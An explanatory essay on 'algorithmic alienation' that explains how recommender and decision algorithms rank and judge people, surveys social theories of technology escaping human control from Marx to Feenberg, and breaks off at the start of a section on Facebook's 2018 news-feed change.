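# Algorithmic alienation: how recommender and decision algorithms come to work against the people they serve

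## What algorithmic alienation means and how the algorithms work

Algorithmic alienation is the condition in which an algorithm that people built to serve them becomes a foreign power over them. For example, someone scrolling through a social media feed skips one video and stops on the next for twelve seconds. The platform logs the pause and from then on shows more videos of that kind. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) lists six possible explanations for the pause. The viewer may enjoy such videos and want more, or the video may have caught their eye without reflecting a preference. They may think it a waste of time and prefer the one they skipped, or think both a waste and want something else. They may have watched out of dislike, or not watched at all because their spouse was talking. The platform records the same pause and changes the feed in the same way in all six cases.

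Alienation, a much older idea, is the condition in which something people have made, or their own activity, becomes a foreign power over them. Karl Marx's account of wage labour is its best-known form. Algorithmic alienation concerns two kinds of algorithm. A recommender system is software that chooses which items a user sees, and in what order, from far more than anyone could view. A decision algorithm is a rule or trained model that decides, or strongly influences, how an institution treats a person, such as whether it approves a benefit claim or how many minutes it gives a courier for a delivery.

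### Three senses of the term

Writers use the phrase in at least three senses, and each calls for different evidence.

One meaning of algorithmic alienation is drift, a growing gap between what a system's makers intended it to do and what it does. Zhang, in *Publicity of Algorithms and Its Realization in Algorithmic Governance*, applies the idea to government software, which is supposed to serve the public benefit openly and fairly but risks losing those qualities in practice. Drift is hard to show because someone must first establish what the makers intended. A company may tell its users that the feed keeps them close to their friends, while its sales staff tell advertisers that the feed holds attention. A feed that holds attention very well does what advertisers were told it would do, but it has drifted from the purpose given to users.

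In the social sense of the term, an algorithm is alienating when it serves its owner at the expense of the people who use it or work under it, even if nothing has malfunctioned. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *From Algorithmic Power to Algorithmic Fetishism*, argue that platforms recast relations between people as seemingly scientific computations, which makes the owners' power look like technical neutrality. *Unveiling Algorithmic Power and Its Abstract Domination in the Digital Intelligence Era* traces the same power to the algorithms' design, where developers build in particular preferences under pressure to make a profit. It describes some users as unconsciously identifying with the system, some as reaching a reasoned compromise with it, and some as resisting it. Both works are theoretical and neither measures what users lose, but they raise the possibility that an algorithm that works better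 could leave its users worse off.

In the third sense, which is psychological, a person comes to feel that their choices are no longer quite their own. Kanbay, Akçam and Arkan (2025), in *Algorithmic Alienation*, divide the experience into a weaker sense of freedom, uncertainty about identity, eroded decision-making and emotional alienation. Brown draws on Harry Frankfurt to explain it philosophically. People have desires, and also views about which desires they want to act on. Someone who keeps acting against those views is, in Frankfurt's phrase, "estranged from himself". A reflective preference is what a person wants on consideration, as opposed to what they click on in the moment. Brown argues that feeds learn from behaviour that is a poor guide to these preferences.

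Some experimental evidence supports this. Brown cites a study in which the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. With no reward for doing so, 78 per cent set these limits and kept them through the final weeks, and screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. Many people, then, use their phones more than they would choose in advance. The experiment did not compare ranking methods, so it does not show how much of the excess comes from the way feeds are ranked.

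Brown also argues that recommendations can help people understand themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept offering her series and playlists with that theme. But when users can't see why something was recommended, it can mislead them as easily as it can feel like a revelation. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim in east London, who sees conservative religious posts and concludes that she must behave like a conservative, when the platform chose the posts based on her neighbourhood.

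The term is new, and Kanbay and colleagues observe that the literature has not yet defined it sufficiently. A large Chinese-language literature uses the equivalent 算法异化 (*suanfa yihua*). *Yihua* is the standard translation of Marx's alienation, but it also means turning into something different, and its use shifts between the two senses. The Hohai University scholars 黄 and 王 (2025), in *引入、异化与驾驭*, write that recommendation algorithms gradually undergo *yihua* under the pull of traffic and capital, which locates the fault in how the system behaves and the cause in who owns it. *Legal Regulation of Big Data Price Discrimination Algorithm* describes the *yihua* of algorithmic power where sellers use data to charge some customers more than others, although there the software does exactly what the seller wants. Li and Liu (2025), in *Beyond "Reverse Adaptation"*, come closest to the psychological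 sense, but the people they describe adapt to algorithms without noticing and forget what they originally wanted. If they are right, people in the worst cases of estrangement do not feel it, so no survey of users would find those cases.

The remedies proposed for algorithmic alienation depend on which sense of the term is meant. Zhang, worried about public software losing its purpose, wants citizens and others affected to help design it. The work on pricing proposes review committees and legal liability. *On Technological Alienation in the Era of Digital Capitalism*, which blames the alliance of technology and capital, calls for an end to capitalist private ownership. Someone who believes a feed has drifted from its purpose will want engineers to repair it, but that repair is irrelevant to someone who thinks the feed serves the wrong interests.

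### How a recommender chooses

Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced together the usual design of a recommender from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. A typical recommender filters items in four stages.

Moderation removes items that break the law or the platform's rules, such as copyright violations or nudity. Automated filters do most of this. They flag some items instead of removing them, so that a later stage can rank them lower.

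Candidate generation cuts the remaining pool to a size that a large statistical model can handle. On platforms where users mostly follow friends, the candidates are mostly posts those friends have made since the user last logged in. On other platforms, a smaller and cruder model picks out around 500 plausible items, and engineers may train it to imitate the larger one. On YouTube, according to Google's documentation for developers, this stage narrows billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, and the viewer eventually sees about ten.

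Ranking gives every candidate a score for this user at this moment and sorts them from highest to lowest.

Re-ranking then adjusts the list as a whole. The ranking stage scores each item separately, so the top ten could all concern the same political dispute. Instagram's Explore page has therefore penalised successive posts from one account, and YouTube has experimented with capping similar videos. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) explains that similar items may engage people more in the short term but spoil the experience over a longer period, so variety can also help the platform keep its users. The institute describes the whole process as a search for the items "most advantageous to a platform's goals".

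Those goals become numbers at the ranking stage. For each pairing of user and post, trained models estimate how likely the user is to like it, comment on it or share it, and how long they will look at it. Recorded behaviour of this kind is engagement. The platform multiplies each estimate by a weight, adds up the results and subtracts penalties for signs of poor quality. Thorburn and colleagues published a simplified formula, which Brown reproduces:

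Value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

P stands for probability, from 0 to 1. The weights are illustrative and don't come from any real company. The formula doesn't specify a unit for viewing time, so this example uses minutes. Suppose a user's feed has room for only one of two posts, either a neighbour's clear explanation of the new bus timetable or a rumour that the council is about to close the swimming pool.

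| Term | Weight | Timetable: estimate | Timetable: points | Rumour: estimate | Rumour: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | +1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Comment | +3 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Share | +10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Viewing time (minutes) | +4 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Fake account | −6 | 0.01 | −0.06 | 0.05 | −0.30 |
| Low-quality news | −7 | 0.02 | −0.14 | 0.10 | −0.70 |
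| Clickbait | −10 | 0.02 | −0.20 | 0.10 | −1.00 |
| **Total** | | | **1.06** | | **1.70** |

The rumour ranks first, although this user is three times as likely to like the timetable post and penalties cancel more than half of the rumour's engagement score. If the platform doubles the clickbait penalty to 20, the timetable post scores 0.86 and the rumour 0.70, so the order flips without any change in the posts or the user.

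Thorburn and colleagues report that YouTube's weights favoured watch time, that TikTok's favoured retention and time in the app, and that some firms used software to tune the weights to raise a single overriding measure such as retention. Companies also need to adjust the weights when their products change. If designers enlarge the like button, for example, people press it more often and each like gives the company less information.

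The social network X (2026) describes a current version of this design in the notes to its code, which it first published in January 2026. Its software turns a user's history into a list of numbers, does the same for every post, and retrieves the posts whose numbers are closest to the user's. A larger model then predicts how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions on each retrieved post, including replying, reposting, opening a photo, muting the author and reporting the post. The post's score is again a weighted sum of these predictions, with negative weights for blocks, mutes and reports. X gives the form of the sum in the notes but not the weights, so a reader cannot tell from them how many likes it takes to cancel one report.

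A weighted sum of this kind is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a system maximises in place of the thing its makers care about. Platforms already record billions of clicks, but nobody can directly measure whether an evening on a feed was worthwhile. Writing in Lawfare, a group that included Instagram policy staff objected to the picture of feeds as pure engagement machines. They pointed out that feeds also use user surveys, the freshness of posts and other signals, and that a company that wants to last must look after the health of its platform. There is little dispute about the facts, since Thorburn and colleagues also say that no real platform optimises for engagement alone. The disagreement is about how much engagement counts relative to other signals, which depends on weights that outsiders seldom see.

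### Systems that learn and systems that write

People often call such software self-learning. In practice, it is retrained on logged behaviour. The model predicts what users will do, the feed shows the posts with the best scores, users react, the platform records the reactions, and engineers or an automatic schedule use the new records to update the model. The update improves the predictions but doesn't change the goal, because people chose the scoring weights, or at least the measure that software uses to tune them.

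However, retraining creates a feedback loop, because the system's output changes users' behaviour and the system then learns from that behaviour. Suppose a feed has 100 slots a day, split evenly between cooking and travel videos, and users click on a tenth of each. Each kind should get five clicks, but by chance cooking gets six and travel gets four. A crude system that allocates slots in proportion to clicks now gives cooking 60 slots and travel 40. At the same click rate, the next day should again bring six clicks for cooking and four for travel, so the data seem to confirm that users prefer cooking when they have no preference.

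A better system would compare clicks per showing, find a rate of one in ten in both cases and correct the mistake. This would not fix the part of the feedback loop in which people change their behavior in response to the algorithm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* gives the example of American politicians who learned to be less civil because uncivil posts drew more attention. By that point the model may be predicting quite accurately, but the supply of posts has changed.

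Self-generating systems write content instead of selecting it. A chatbot such as ChatGPT composes its answer word by word for one person. Its developers first train it to continue text, then train it further to raise a score called a reward signal. Chatbots and recommender systems are closely related technologies. For example, X adapted its ranking model from Grok-1, a language model that the company xAI had released, and uses it to predict reactions instead of producing sentences.

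A recommender selects from what people have already made, so a feed cannot contain a flattering lie about a particular user unless somebody has posted one. A generator writes new text and can produce such a lie whether or not anyone asks for it. Its output is also harder for outsiders to inspect, because thousands of people may see a viral post, but often only one person reads a given chatbot reply.

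### Decision algorithms

A decision algorithm takes a record about a person, applies a rule or a model, and returns a result that an institution acts on, with or without review by an official. The legal scholar 陈 (2023), in *平台滥用算法权力的法律规制*, describes systems that have quietly become part of daily life and that predict people's work performance, ability to repay a loan and needs. A Chinese legal article in translation at CSIS, a Washington research institute, adds court sentencing and biometric identification to the list.

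Many of these systems flag people for suspicion. When honest people far outnumber dishonest ones, even a low error rate can cast suspicion on many innocent people, a harm that no one planned. In another invented example, a benefits office screens 100,000 claimants, of whom 1,000 have misreported their income. Its check catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest claimants. That makes 900 correct flags and 4,950 false ones, so about 85 per cent of the people flagged have done nothing wrong. The office could still truthfully say that its check clears 95 per cent of honest claimants. The errors may also be uneven, since 顾 and 郭 (2025) report in *算法偏误的公共治理*, a study of algorithmic bias in public policy, that some social groups are misidentified more often than others.

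People subject to a decision algorithm are in a weaker position than people using a feed. A bored viewer can close the app. Since March 2022, China has also required platforms to offer a convenient way to turn off algorithmic recommendations, according to another CSIS article. A claimant who needs a benefit cannot opt out in this way, and a courier who ignores the deadline may lose the job. Many people do not know that an algorithm helped decide their case. *算法行政* (刘, 郑 and 曹, 2024), a review of research on algorithms in public administration, lists opacity and weak democratic accountability among the main risks.

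Recommender and decision algorithms also differ in the feedback they produce. When people tire of a feed, their viewing time drops and the company notices. When an office wrongly refuses someone, its records may look the same as if the refusal were correct. Decisions can also create the evidence that appears to confirm them. In *Paradoxes and Paradigm Shifts in the Logical Presuppositions of Algorithmic Governance*, Zhang and Li count this self-fulfilling prophecy among the built-in paradoxes of government by algorithm. For instance, a forecast that sends more police to one district will lead to more recorded offences there, even if the residents behave no differently from their neighbours.

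### Hostility without intention

An algorithm is called hostile here when its effects work against a person's interests. The word doesn't imply that the machine has intentions or feelings. In the swimming-pool example, a rumour outranks useful information without any such intention. The Knight First Amendment Institute compares platforms with road traffic, where a new road can slow everybody down although no driver or planner wanted that. Brown gives the example of Netflix, where black users reported in 2018 that the films suggested to them seemed to match their race. Brown explains this as a side effect of searching for whatever pattern best predicted engagement.

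In *Before Ethical Thoughts*, Xu argues that machine learning's dependence on data, the biases it absorbs from that data and its opacity are innate technical defects, which critics should discuss as such before they pass moral judgement. This is a useful warning against blaming every bad outcome on someone's bad intentions. But even when a method's defects are unavoidable, those who choose to use it are still responsible for that choice, particularly where the people affected cannot leave.

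Four questions help to distinguish alleged cases: what the stated aim was, what the system actually optimised, who could see the harm, and who could stop it. If the system optimised something other than the stated aim, it may have drifted. If the two match and people still suffer, the aim itself may have favoured the owner, or the harm may have another cause, such as a harsh law that the algorithm merely applied. The last two questions are separate because the person who can see the harm is often not the person who can stop it. The viewer who paused for twelve seconds knows that a spouse was talking but has no access to the model's weights, while the engineer who can change the weights sees only the length of the pause.

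## Social theories of technology escaping human control

Since the 1840s, social theorists have tried to explain how things that people make come to rule them. Karl Marx traced the power of the machine to the person who owns it. Twentieth-century writers blamed poor foresight, badly stated goals or the momentum of technology as a whole, and their critics answered that talk of runaway machines hides the people responsible. If Marx is right, rewriting a feed's scoring formula will do little for its users while the same company owns it, but if the mathematician Norbert Wiener is right to blame badly stated goals, a new owner will do little unless the formula changes too.

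### Marx on work and machinery

Marx's *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, first published in 1932, begins with wage labour. The employer owns what the worker makes and sells it to pay for more machinery and hired labour, so the harder the worker works, the stronger the employer becomes. Marx compares this with religion, arguing that the more people credit to God, the less they keep for themselves.

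Marx finds four kinds of estrangement in wage labour. Workers are estranged from the product, which they do not own and which comes back as capital with power over them. They are also estranged from the work itself, which belongs to the employer, so they feel at home only when it stops. As evidence, Marx says that people shun such work "like the plague" once nothing forces them to do it. He thinks wage labour also estranges people from their "species-being", the human capacity to choose an activity consciously and to make things beyond immediate need, because it reduces that capacity to a way of staying alive. Finally, it estranges people from one another, since each sees the others from the position he holds at work.

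Marx then asks who holds this power over the worker. He considers the gods and nature, rejects both, and concludes that the alien being "can only be man himself". If a product dominates the person who made it, somebody else must own it. For Marx, then, saying that technology has taken over is an incomplete explanation because it leaves out the owner.

In *Capital Volume One*, Marx examines the cotton mill through two descriptions of the automatic factory by Andrew Ure, who admired it. Ure first describes workers cooperating to tend a system of machines, and then a vast automaton in which people are merely organs, subordinate to the engine that drives it. Marx thinks the first description could fit large-scale machinery anywhere, while the second shows what machinery becomes under capital.

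In Marx's account of the factory, the craftsman's skill passes into the machine, and the worker who remains has to keep up with its pace. Minding a machine takes little time to learn, so the owner can easily replace anyone who objects. Marx concludes that the instruments of labour employ the worker, when it ought to be the other way round. He thought this was true of all capitalist production but became a physical fact only in the factory. *Marx’s Economic Manuscripts of 1861-63* had already made the broader claim that the conditions of labour, which include materials and premises as well as tools, employ the worker.

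Some of his best evidence concerns machines that owners brought in to defeat their workers. James Nasmyth, who invented the steam hammer, told a commission on trade unions that he introduced self-acting tools because of the long engineers' strikes of 1851. He cut the number of adult men he employed from 1,500 to 750 and considerably increased his profits. Ure praised the self-acting mule, a spinning machine, as a way to restore order among the workers. These machines hurt the workers while remaining under their owners' control and serving the owners' purposes.

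Marx nevertheless refuses to blame machinery. He writes that machinery by itself shortens working hours and lightens labour, and that it does the opposite only in the service of capital. He recounts two centuries of attacks on machines. Leiden's weavers rioted over the ribbon loom, Hamburg's senate ordered it burned in public, and an Italian abbé reported that the mayor of Danzig had secretly had its inventor murdered. Marx says workers needed time and experience before they turned their attacks from the machines to the way owners used them. He also mocks economists who treated every complaint about the use of machinery as a complaint about machinery. He compares them to Dickens's murderer Bill Sikes, whom he imagines telling a jury that the knife cut the throat and that nobody would want a world without knives.

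Marx's distinction between the machine and its use leaves open how much of the self-acting mule workers would have to rebuild if they took over the mill. If engineers built the mule to make strikers replaceable, its purpose lies partly in its design, and the workers would inherit a machine for disciplining workers.

Marx's theory also fits some algorithms better than others. A feed trained on its viewers' behaviour comes close to his estranged product, because the platform owns the resulting model and uses it to influence the same viewers. But his test for estranged activity was that people avoid it when nothing compels them, and people open feeds without being compelled. The screen-time experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests that many would like to open them less, but that conflict is within a person rather than with an employer. The theory fits a courier racing a deadline set by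 software much more easily.

### Good intentions and literal-minded machines

Marx's factory owners got what they wanted, so his account is less help with harm that nobody wanted. In 1936 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton took up that problem in "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". He gave five reasons why deliberate acts produce results that no one planned:

- People lack the relevant knowledge, and often have to act before they could acquire it.
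- They make errors, typically by assuming that what worked before will work again.
- They want the immediate result so badly that they do not consider anything further. Merton called this the "imperious immediacy of interest".
- They act on a basic value and disregard the consequences. His example was the Protestant ascetics whose hard work and thrift produced the wealth that undermined their asceticism.
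- A public prediction changes the behaviour it describes. Marx's forecast of ever greater misery encouraged workers to organise, Merton argued, and this slowed the trend that Marx had forecast.

Merton's list of causes of unforeseen consequences includes wilful inattention as well as honest ignorance. A company whose staff badly want this quarter's growth may truthfully say that it did not foresee a harm, because nobody looked. Merton also warned that people's later accounts of their purposes are unreliable, giving the example of a rider who was thrown from his horse and said that he was simply dismounting. Evidence that an algorithm has drifted therefore has to come from records made before the harm became known.

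Wiener (1960) gave the problem a more technical form in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He argued against the belief that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it, which seemed to imply that they can always step in and change its course.

His counterexample was a program that played checkers. Simple game-playing machines of the time gave fixed numerical weights to factors such as pieces won and their freedom to move, and chose the move with the highest total. A learning machine also kept a record of past games and periodically worked out which weights went with winning. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Firms do something similar when they let software tune the weights of a feed to increase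 retention.

People had still chosen the goal of winning, but Wiener worried that they would lose track of the steps the machine takes to pursue it, while the machine acts faster than they can respond. One of his examples doesn't require a machine that learns. A bottle factory's owner programs it for maximum production, and unsold bottles bankrupt him before he finds out that he should have stopped six months earlier.

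An off switch does not help someone who does not know when to use it. Wiener compares this with locomotor ataxia, a condition in which patients have working muscles but cannot stand because they cannot feel where their limbs are. The comparison fits recommender feeds fairly well. Their engineers mostly lack a measure of whether people were glad to have clicked, though they can often change a ranking weight and soon see the effect on clicks.

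Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine they cannot interrupt in time had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". He retells W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation from the factory where machinery has just killed his son. If its scoring rules did not match what the country wanted, a military program trained on war games could likewise win on points at the cost of national survival.

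In Wiener's argument, disaster requires both that the machine's stated purpose is wrong and that nobody corrects it in time. He says much less about conflicts between people over the purpose. In his bottle factory example, the owner himself is ruined, so he has every reason to stop the machine once he knows. The owner of an advertising-funded feed, by contrast, may profit while its viewers are harmed. A machine that perfectly fulfils its owner's real purpose would pass Wiener's test but could still harm everyone else.

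### Technique and drift

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul thought that what he called *la technique* mattered more than who owned a technology or what goal it served. The term covers machines and every other method that people have worked out rationally and judge by its efficiency, from office management to propaganda. It is the subject of his book *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954 and in English ten years later.

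Ellul argued that technique augments itself, because an improvement in one process creates a problem that only another improvement can solve. The flying shuttle let weavers work faster than spinners could supply them with yarn. The spinning jenny then produced more yarn than the weavers could use, and the power loom followed. No one planned this series, as each inventor was only dealing with the problem at hand. Ellul added that technical progress is irreversible within a civilisation and tends to accelerate, since people soon apply a method from one field to others.

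Ellul thought that people still take part in this process but that their decisions count for little. *Autonomous Technology* (Winner, 1977) quotes him as saying that someone comparing techniques can choose only the most efficient one, and that a machine could do the same. An engineer who tests two versions of a feed and keeps whichever scores higher comes close to this description. Ellul also thought it useless to complain about capitalism, because he believed that technique had created the modern world and that a socialist state would adopt the same efficient methods.

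The weak point is the word "efficient", because a method is efficient only at producing some result, and somebody has to decide which result and what to count against it. The scoring formula that ranked the swimming-pool rumour above the bus timetable collected engagement efficiently but was very bad at informing people. Ellul answered that people no longer really discuss their ends, but assume that everyone knows what happiness or liberty is and put their effort into the means. This may often be true, but it is a habit that people can break, and companies do sometimes argue about what their systems should measure.

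The idea of autonomous technology still has defenders. In *Niklas Luhmann and Jacques Ellul on the Autonomy of Technology*, Lovasz (2023) combines Ellul's work with the systems theory of the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann to argue that technology is a self-referential system, autonomous from human beings and from society's other systems. The claim requires only that technical operations follow from earlier technical operations, not that machines have a will.

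Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, adopted much of Ellul's analysis but did not think that technology develops towards a fixed end. He preferred the term "technological drift". People develop many technologies, each for narrow reasons, and these interact in unexpected ways, taking society in a direction that nobody chose. This is broader than a single algorithm drifting from its designers' aims, because a society can drift even when every device does exactly what its designers intended.

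Winner's best example comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Lapps, reindeer herders in northern Finland, after snowmobiles arrived there in the 1960s. A schoolteacher brought the first one for fishing trips. The herders saw that snowmobiles would let them do the annual roundup in a single operation, and they gave up the winter herding that had kept people and animals in close contact. The tame reindeer went wild. Herds shrank, possibly because the mechanised roundups strained pregnant females. Snowmobiles cost money to buy and run, so many families sold their animals and stopped herding. Some people became unemployed, which was new to their society, and a highly egalitarian community very quickly became unequal.

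The herders had knowingly chosen the snowmobile, and it did make herding faster, but they did not choose its other effects. No employer imposed the machine on them, as in Marx's mill, and no one misstated its purpose, as in Wiener's factory. Pelto thought that technology explained a great deal, but that differences between individuals also affected who did better.

Winner thought that drift causes a particular problem for democracy. In American theories of interest-group politics, people recognise their interests, organise and bargain. But if nobody foresees an effect, the people it will harm have no reason to organise until it happens, and then they can only ask for compensation. A popular proposal in the 1970s was to study new technologies in advance and warn those affected. Winner called this a patch. He pointed out that thinkers since Solon of Athens had regarded unforeseeable results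 as part of all action, and he doubted that more research would end them.

Winner's other main idea, reverse adaptation, is that people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. He thought that large technical systems often reverse the usual order, in which someone wants a thing, picks a tool and judges the result by the original wish. For example, the wish to get about becomes a wish for a car, which then becomes a need for roads and fuel.

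Measurement has an especially strong effect of this kind because a measuring technique registers some things and misses others. American college entrance tests began as a way to find out what students had learned, but they came to determine what students learned. The tests at the time consisted of pencil marks that a computer could score, so they could not assess writing. An official of the testing organisation reported teachers' warnings that schools would not value writing if the tests did not require it.

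Wiener's bankrupt bottle-maker still knows what he wanted and can see that he did not get it. Reverse adaptation is worse in this respect, because people come to want what the system provides and may report that it works well. Someone who joined a social network to keep up with friends and now cares mainly about follower numbers could be satisfied with it. Li and Liu take up this idea and its name in their work on people who forget what they originally wanted. But reverse adaptation is hard to prove, because people also change their minds for good reasons, and without a record of what they wanted before, a researcher cannot easily tell adaptation from learning.

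### The people behind "out of control"

From the 1980s, a group of sociologists and historians objected that this way of talking made technology look far more inevitable than it was. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the history of the bicycle to make this case in "The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts" (1984). Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s because it was fast and daring, while many other people thought it dangerous. Inventors introduced the air tyre to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists laughed at it until riders who used it began winning. The low-wheeled bicycle looks like the natural design to people who have forgotten the alternatives, but it came out of these disputes between groups who wanted different things.

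Andrew Feenberg, an American philosopher who studied with the critical theorist Herbert Marcuse, argued in *Questioning Technology* (1999) and other books that the design of technology is political. Engineering requirements usually leave several workable designs, and social interests decide among them. Once a choice becomes part of standards and training, engineers treat it as simply the correct way to build the thing. Feenberg calls such a hidden choice a technical code. In his view, people who call technology "out of control" overlook those who made these choices and those who could make different ones.

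One of his cases is the steamboat boiler. Exploding boilers killed many passengers on American rivers in the first half of the nineteenth century. Shipowners took continued ticket sales as evidence that passengers accepted the risk and did not want to pay for safer boats. Congress imposed standards in 1852, and safety became part of what engineers meant by a boiler. The owners' argument also appears in debates about feeds, where companies can point to people's continued use as proof that they are content.

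Feenberg's other well-known example is Minitel, a network of terminals that the French telephone authority gave to households in the 1980s for looking up information. Users turned it into a place to send messages and flirt with strangers. Their success suggests that users can change a system's purpose without owning it, although Minitel's users were lucky that the network let them write to one another. People scrolling a feed have no comparable way to change how it is ranked.

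Feenberg also addresses a gap in Marx's argument. He agrees that capitalist design favours those in power, but he thinks that new owners who keep the old designs will keep much of the old domination, as the Soviet Union did when it imported capitalist methods of factory management.

Winner had answered most of this before the constructivists published it. He accepted that people make decisions. Aristotle Onassis chose to build a fleet of supertankers, and his engineers chose their hulls. But when a badly built tanker breaks up and covers a beach in oil, it makes little sense to tell the people who live there that "we" chose this. Winner writes, "we do not remember having been consulted." Most people have to adapt to choices made by a few. In a 1993 essay, "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty", he added that constructivists study the groups that had a say in a design and tend to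 miss those that had none. He also complained that they explain the origins of technologies but neglect their effects on people.

The more careful determinists do not claim that control is impossible. Winner quotes the economist Robert Heilbroner, who regarded technological determinism as the problem of a particular historical period, when technical change has broken loose and the institutions that might guide it are still rudimentary. Feenberg could accept almost all of that. The two sides still disagree about how much choice decision-makers had, given their competitors and the equipment already in place. The steamboat boiler case supports Feenberg, since a law changed the design and steamboats kept running, but the change came only after decades and many deaths.

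### Traps, owners and algorithms

The anthropologist Nick Seaver brought this debate to recommender systems in "Captivating Algorithms" (2019), which draws on fieldwork with people who build music recommenders in the United States. In the 2000s, researchers mostly judged a recommender by how accurately it predicted users' ratings. In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could improve its predictions by 10 per cent. Companies later moved towards measuring whether people stayed and came back, and some of the developers Seaver met spoke openly of hooking users.

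Seaver compares music recommenders to animal traps. A hunter builds a trap around a model of how the animal behaves, and the animal's own movement sets it off, even when the hunter is away. This explains how a recommender can seem to run by itself and still carry out somebody's intention. Seaver intends the comparison as more than an accusation. Anthropologists have long described traps as a kind of persuasion that works only if the trapper understands what the prey wants. Developers also hope that listeners will enjoy the music.

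His fieldwork is good evidence about how developers think, and it suggests that at least some of them meant to hold people's attention. It does not measure what happens to listeners. It is also hard to tell from usage data whether someone returns every day because the service is excellent or because they can't stop using it.

Chinese Marxist writers put more emphasis on who profits. *On Technological Alienation in the Era of Digital Capitalism* describes a cycle of exploitation at work, false and excessive consumer demand, and social contact that has moved online, all of which it attributes to how capital uses technology. *Unveiling Algorithmic Power and Its Abstract Domination in the Digital Intelligence Era* adds that people feel formally free while an algorithm shapes what they can do without their noticing. *The Phenomenon of Technological Alienation in Short Online Videos and the Countermeasures*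 (2025) applies the same tradition to short video. It blames the alliance of capital and technology, but also platform power and a habit of judging everything as a means to an end, which brings it closer to Ellul.

These works agree on much of the diagnosis, but only *On Technological Alienation* calls for an end to private ownership. *Unveiling Algorithmic Power* proposes bringing humanistic aims into the allocation of capital and limiting capital's control through ethical norms and institutions, and the work on short video recommends better supervision and stronger laws. If private ownership is the decisive cause, these milder measures should bring only partial relief.

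Hu and Wang (2026), in *Automation of Social Production and Its Consequences*, offer the most ambitious of these theories. They describe three stages of modern society. In industrial society, Marx's factory turned workers into organs of a machine. In the technological society of Ellul and Marcuse, technical methods spread from the factory to the rest of life. In cybernetic society, their third stage, people connect themselves to networks and become organs of those too, but as consumers, a role that doesn't end with a work shift. For example, people log in to collect a reward, complete small tasks for points, and go to a shop at the time printed on a coupon.

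Hu and Wang also borrow the idea of a "viewer society" from the Norwegian sociologist Thomas Mathiesen. Michel Foucault had described modern institutions in which a few people watch the many. Mathiesen added that mass media let the many watch the few. Hu and Wang argue that phones have combined the two, so that everyone can watch and expose everyone else. Users therefore put a good deal of pressure on one another, in addition to the pressure from the owner.

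Hu and Wang are not entirely consistent about the cause of the harm. They note that Ellul put technique in the place Marx had given to capital, and at times they follow him, writing that AI will necessarily impose its own operating principles on society. Yet they conclude that the real task is to change the mode of production that has so far left people with technology's bad effects. If AI does impose its own principles, a new mode of production would have to deal with them too. They argue from theory and familiar examples, so they cannot show whether the technology or the mode of production is causing the harm.

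*Technē to algorithm* (Karahan Alp, 2026) uses Marcuse's ideas to compare Spotify with Resonate, a music-streaming cooperative. Alp argues that Spotify turns listening into data and hides standardisation behind personal recommendations. Resonate offers more transparency and shared ownership, although the wider infrastructure still constrains it. The comparison is philosophical and does not measure whether Resonate's listeners are better off. Even if they were, ownership might not be the only reason, because the two platforms also differ in their economic arrangements.

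### What each theory predicts

Most of these writers never saw a recommender system, so the predictions below are inferences from their arguments.

| Theory | Who benefits? | Are the makers surprised? | Would a new owner cure the harm? | Would a new objective cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marx and the Chinese Marxists | The owner | Rarely | Yes, if the new owner also uses it differently | Only as far as profit allows |
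| Merton | Possibly nobody | Yes, though some chose not to look | Not by itself | Perhaps, with new side effects |
| Wiener | Possibly nobody, including the owner | Yes | No | Yes, if it is the right one |
| Ellul | No group for long | By particular effects | No | No, because efficiency will govern the next one too |
| Winner | Those who adapt fastest | At first, and later they may not notice | Not much | Only if people recover their earlier aims |
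| Feenberg | Groups with a say in the design | Less than they claim | Only with a redesign | Yes, if the people affected help to choose it |
| Seaver | The company, and to some extent the user | Not by the fact that users stay | Only if the new owner need not hold users | Yes, if it stops rewarding captivity |

The most informative test would be for a company to change its algorithm's objective while its owners stay the same. If the harm then falls and the company keeps the new objective, Wiener looks right. If the harm falls but the company returns to the old objective because revenue also fell, that favours Marx, since the engineers knew how to reduce the harm but the owners could not afford the lost revenue. If the harm does not fall, its cause may lie entirely outside the algorithm.

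Public agencies provide another test because they have no shareholders. Harm from a government's decision algorithm is consistent with Ellul's theory, since he expected every kind of state to adopt the same methods. A Marxist could answer that governments also cut costs at the expense of the poor, but would need evidence that officials designed the system as they did for that reason.

Ellul's theory is the hardest to refute because he could count any new regulation as another technique. The clearest evidence against it would be people dismantling an efficient system and not replacing it.

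## Facebook's 2018 change to its news feed

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its news feed, the page of posts users see when they open the site, would favour posts likely to start "meaningful" interactions between people. Over the next three years the company's researchers found that the new ranking also favoured angry and divisive posts. Outsiders know this because Frances Haugen, a former member of Facebook's civic integrity team, shared internal documents. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues count more than 1,300 of them in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*. The documents give an unusually full record of what the company wanted, what it measured and what its staff knew.

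### Two reasons for the change

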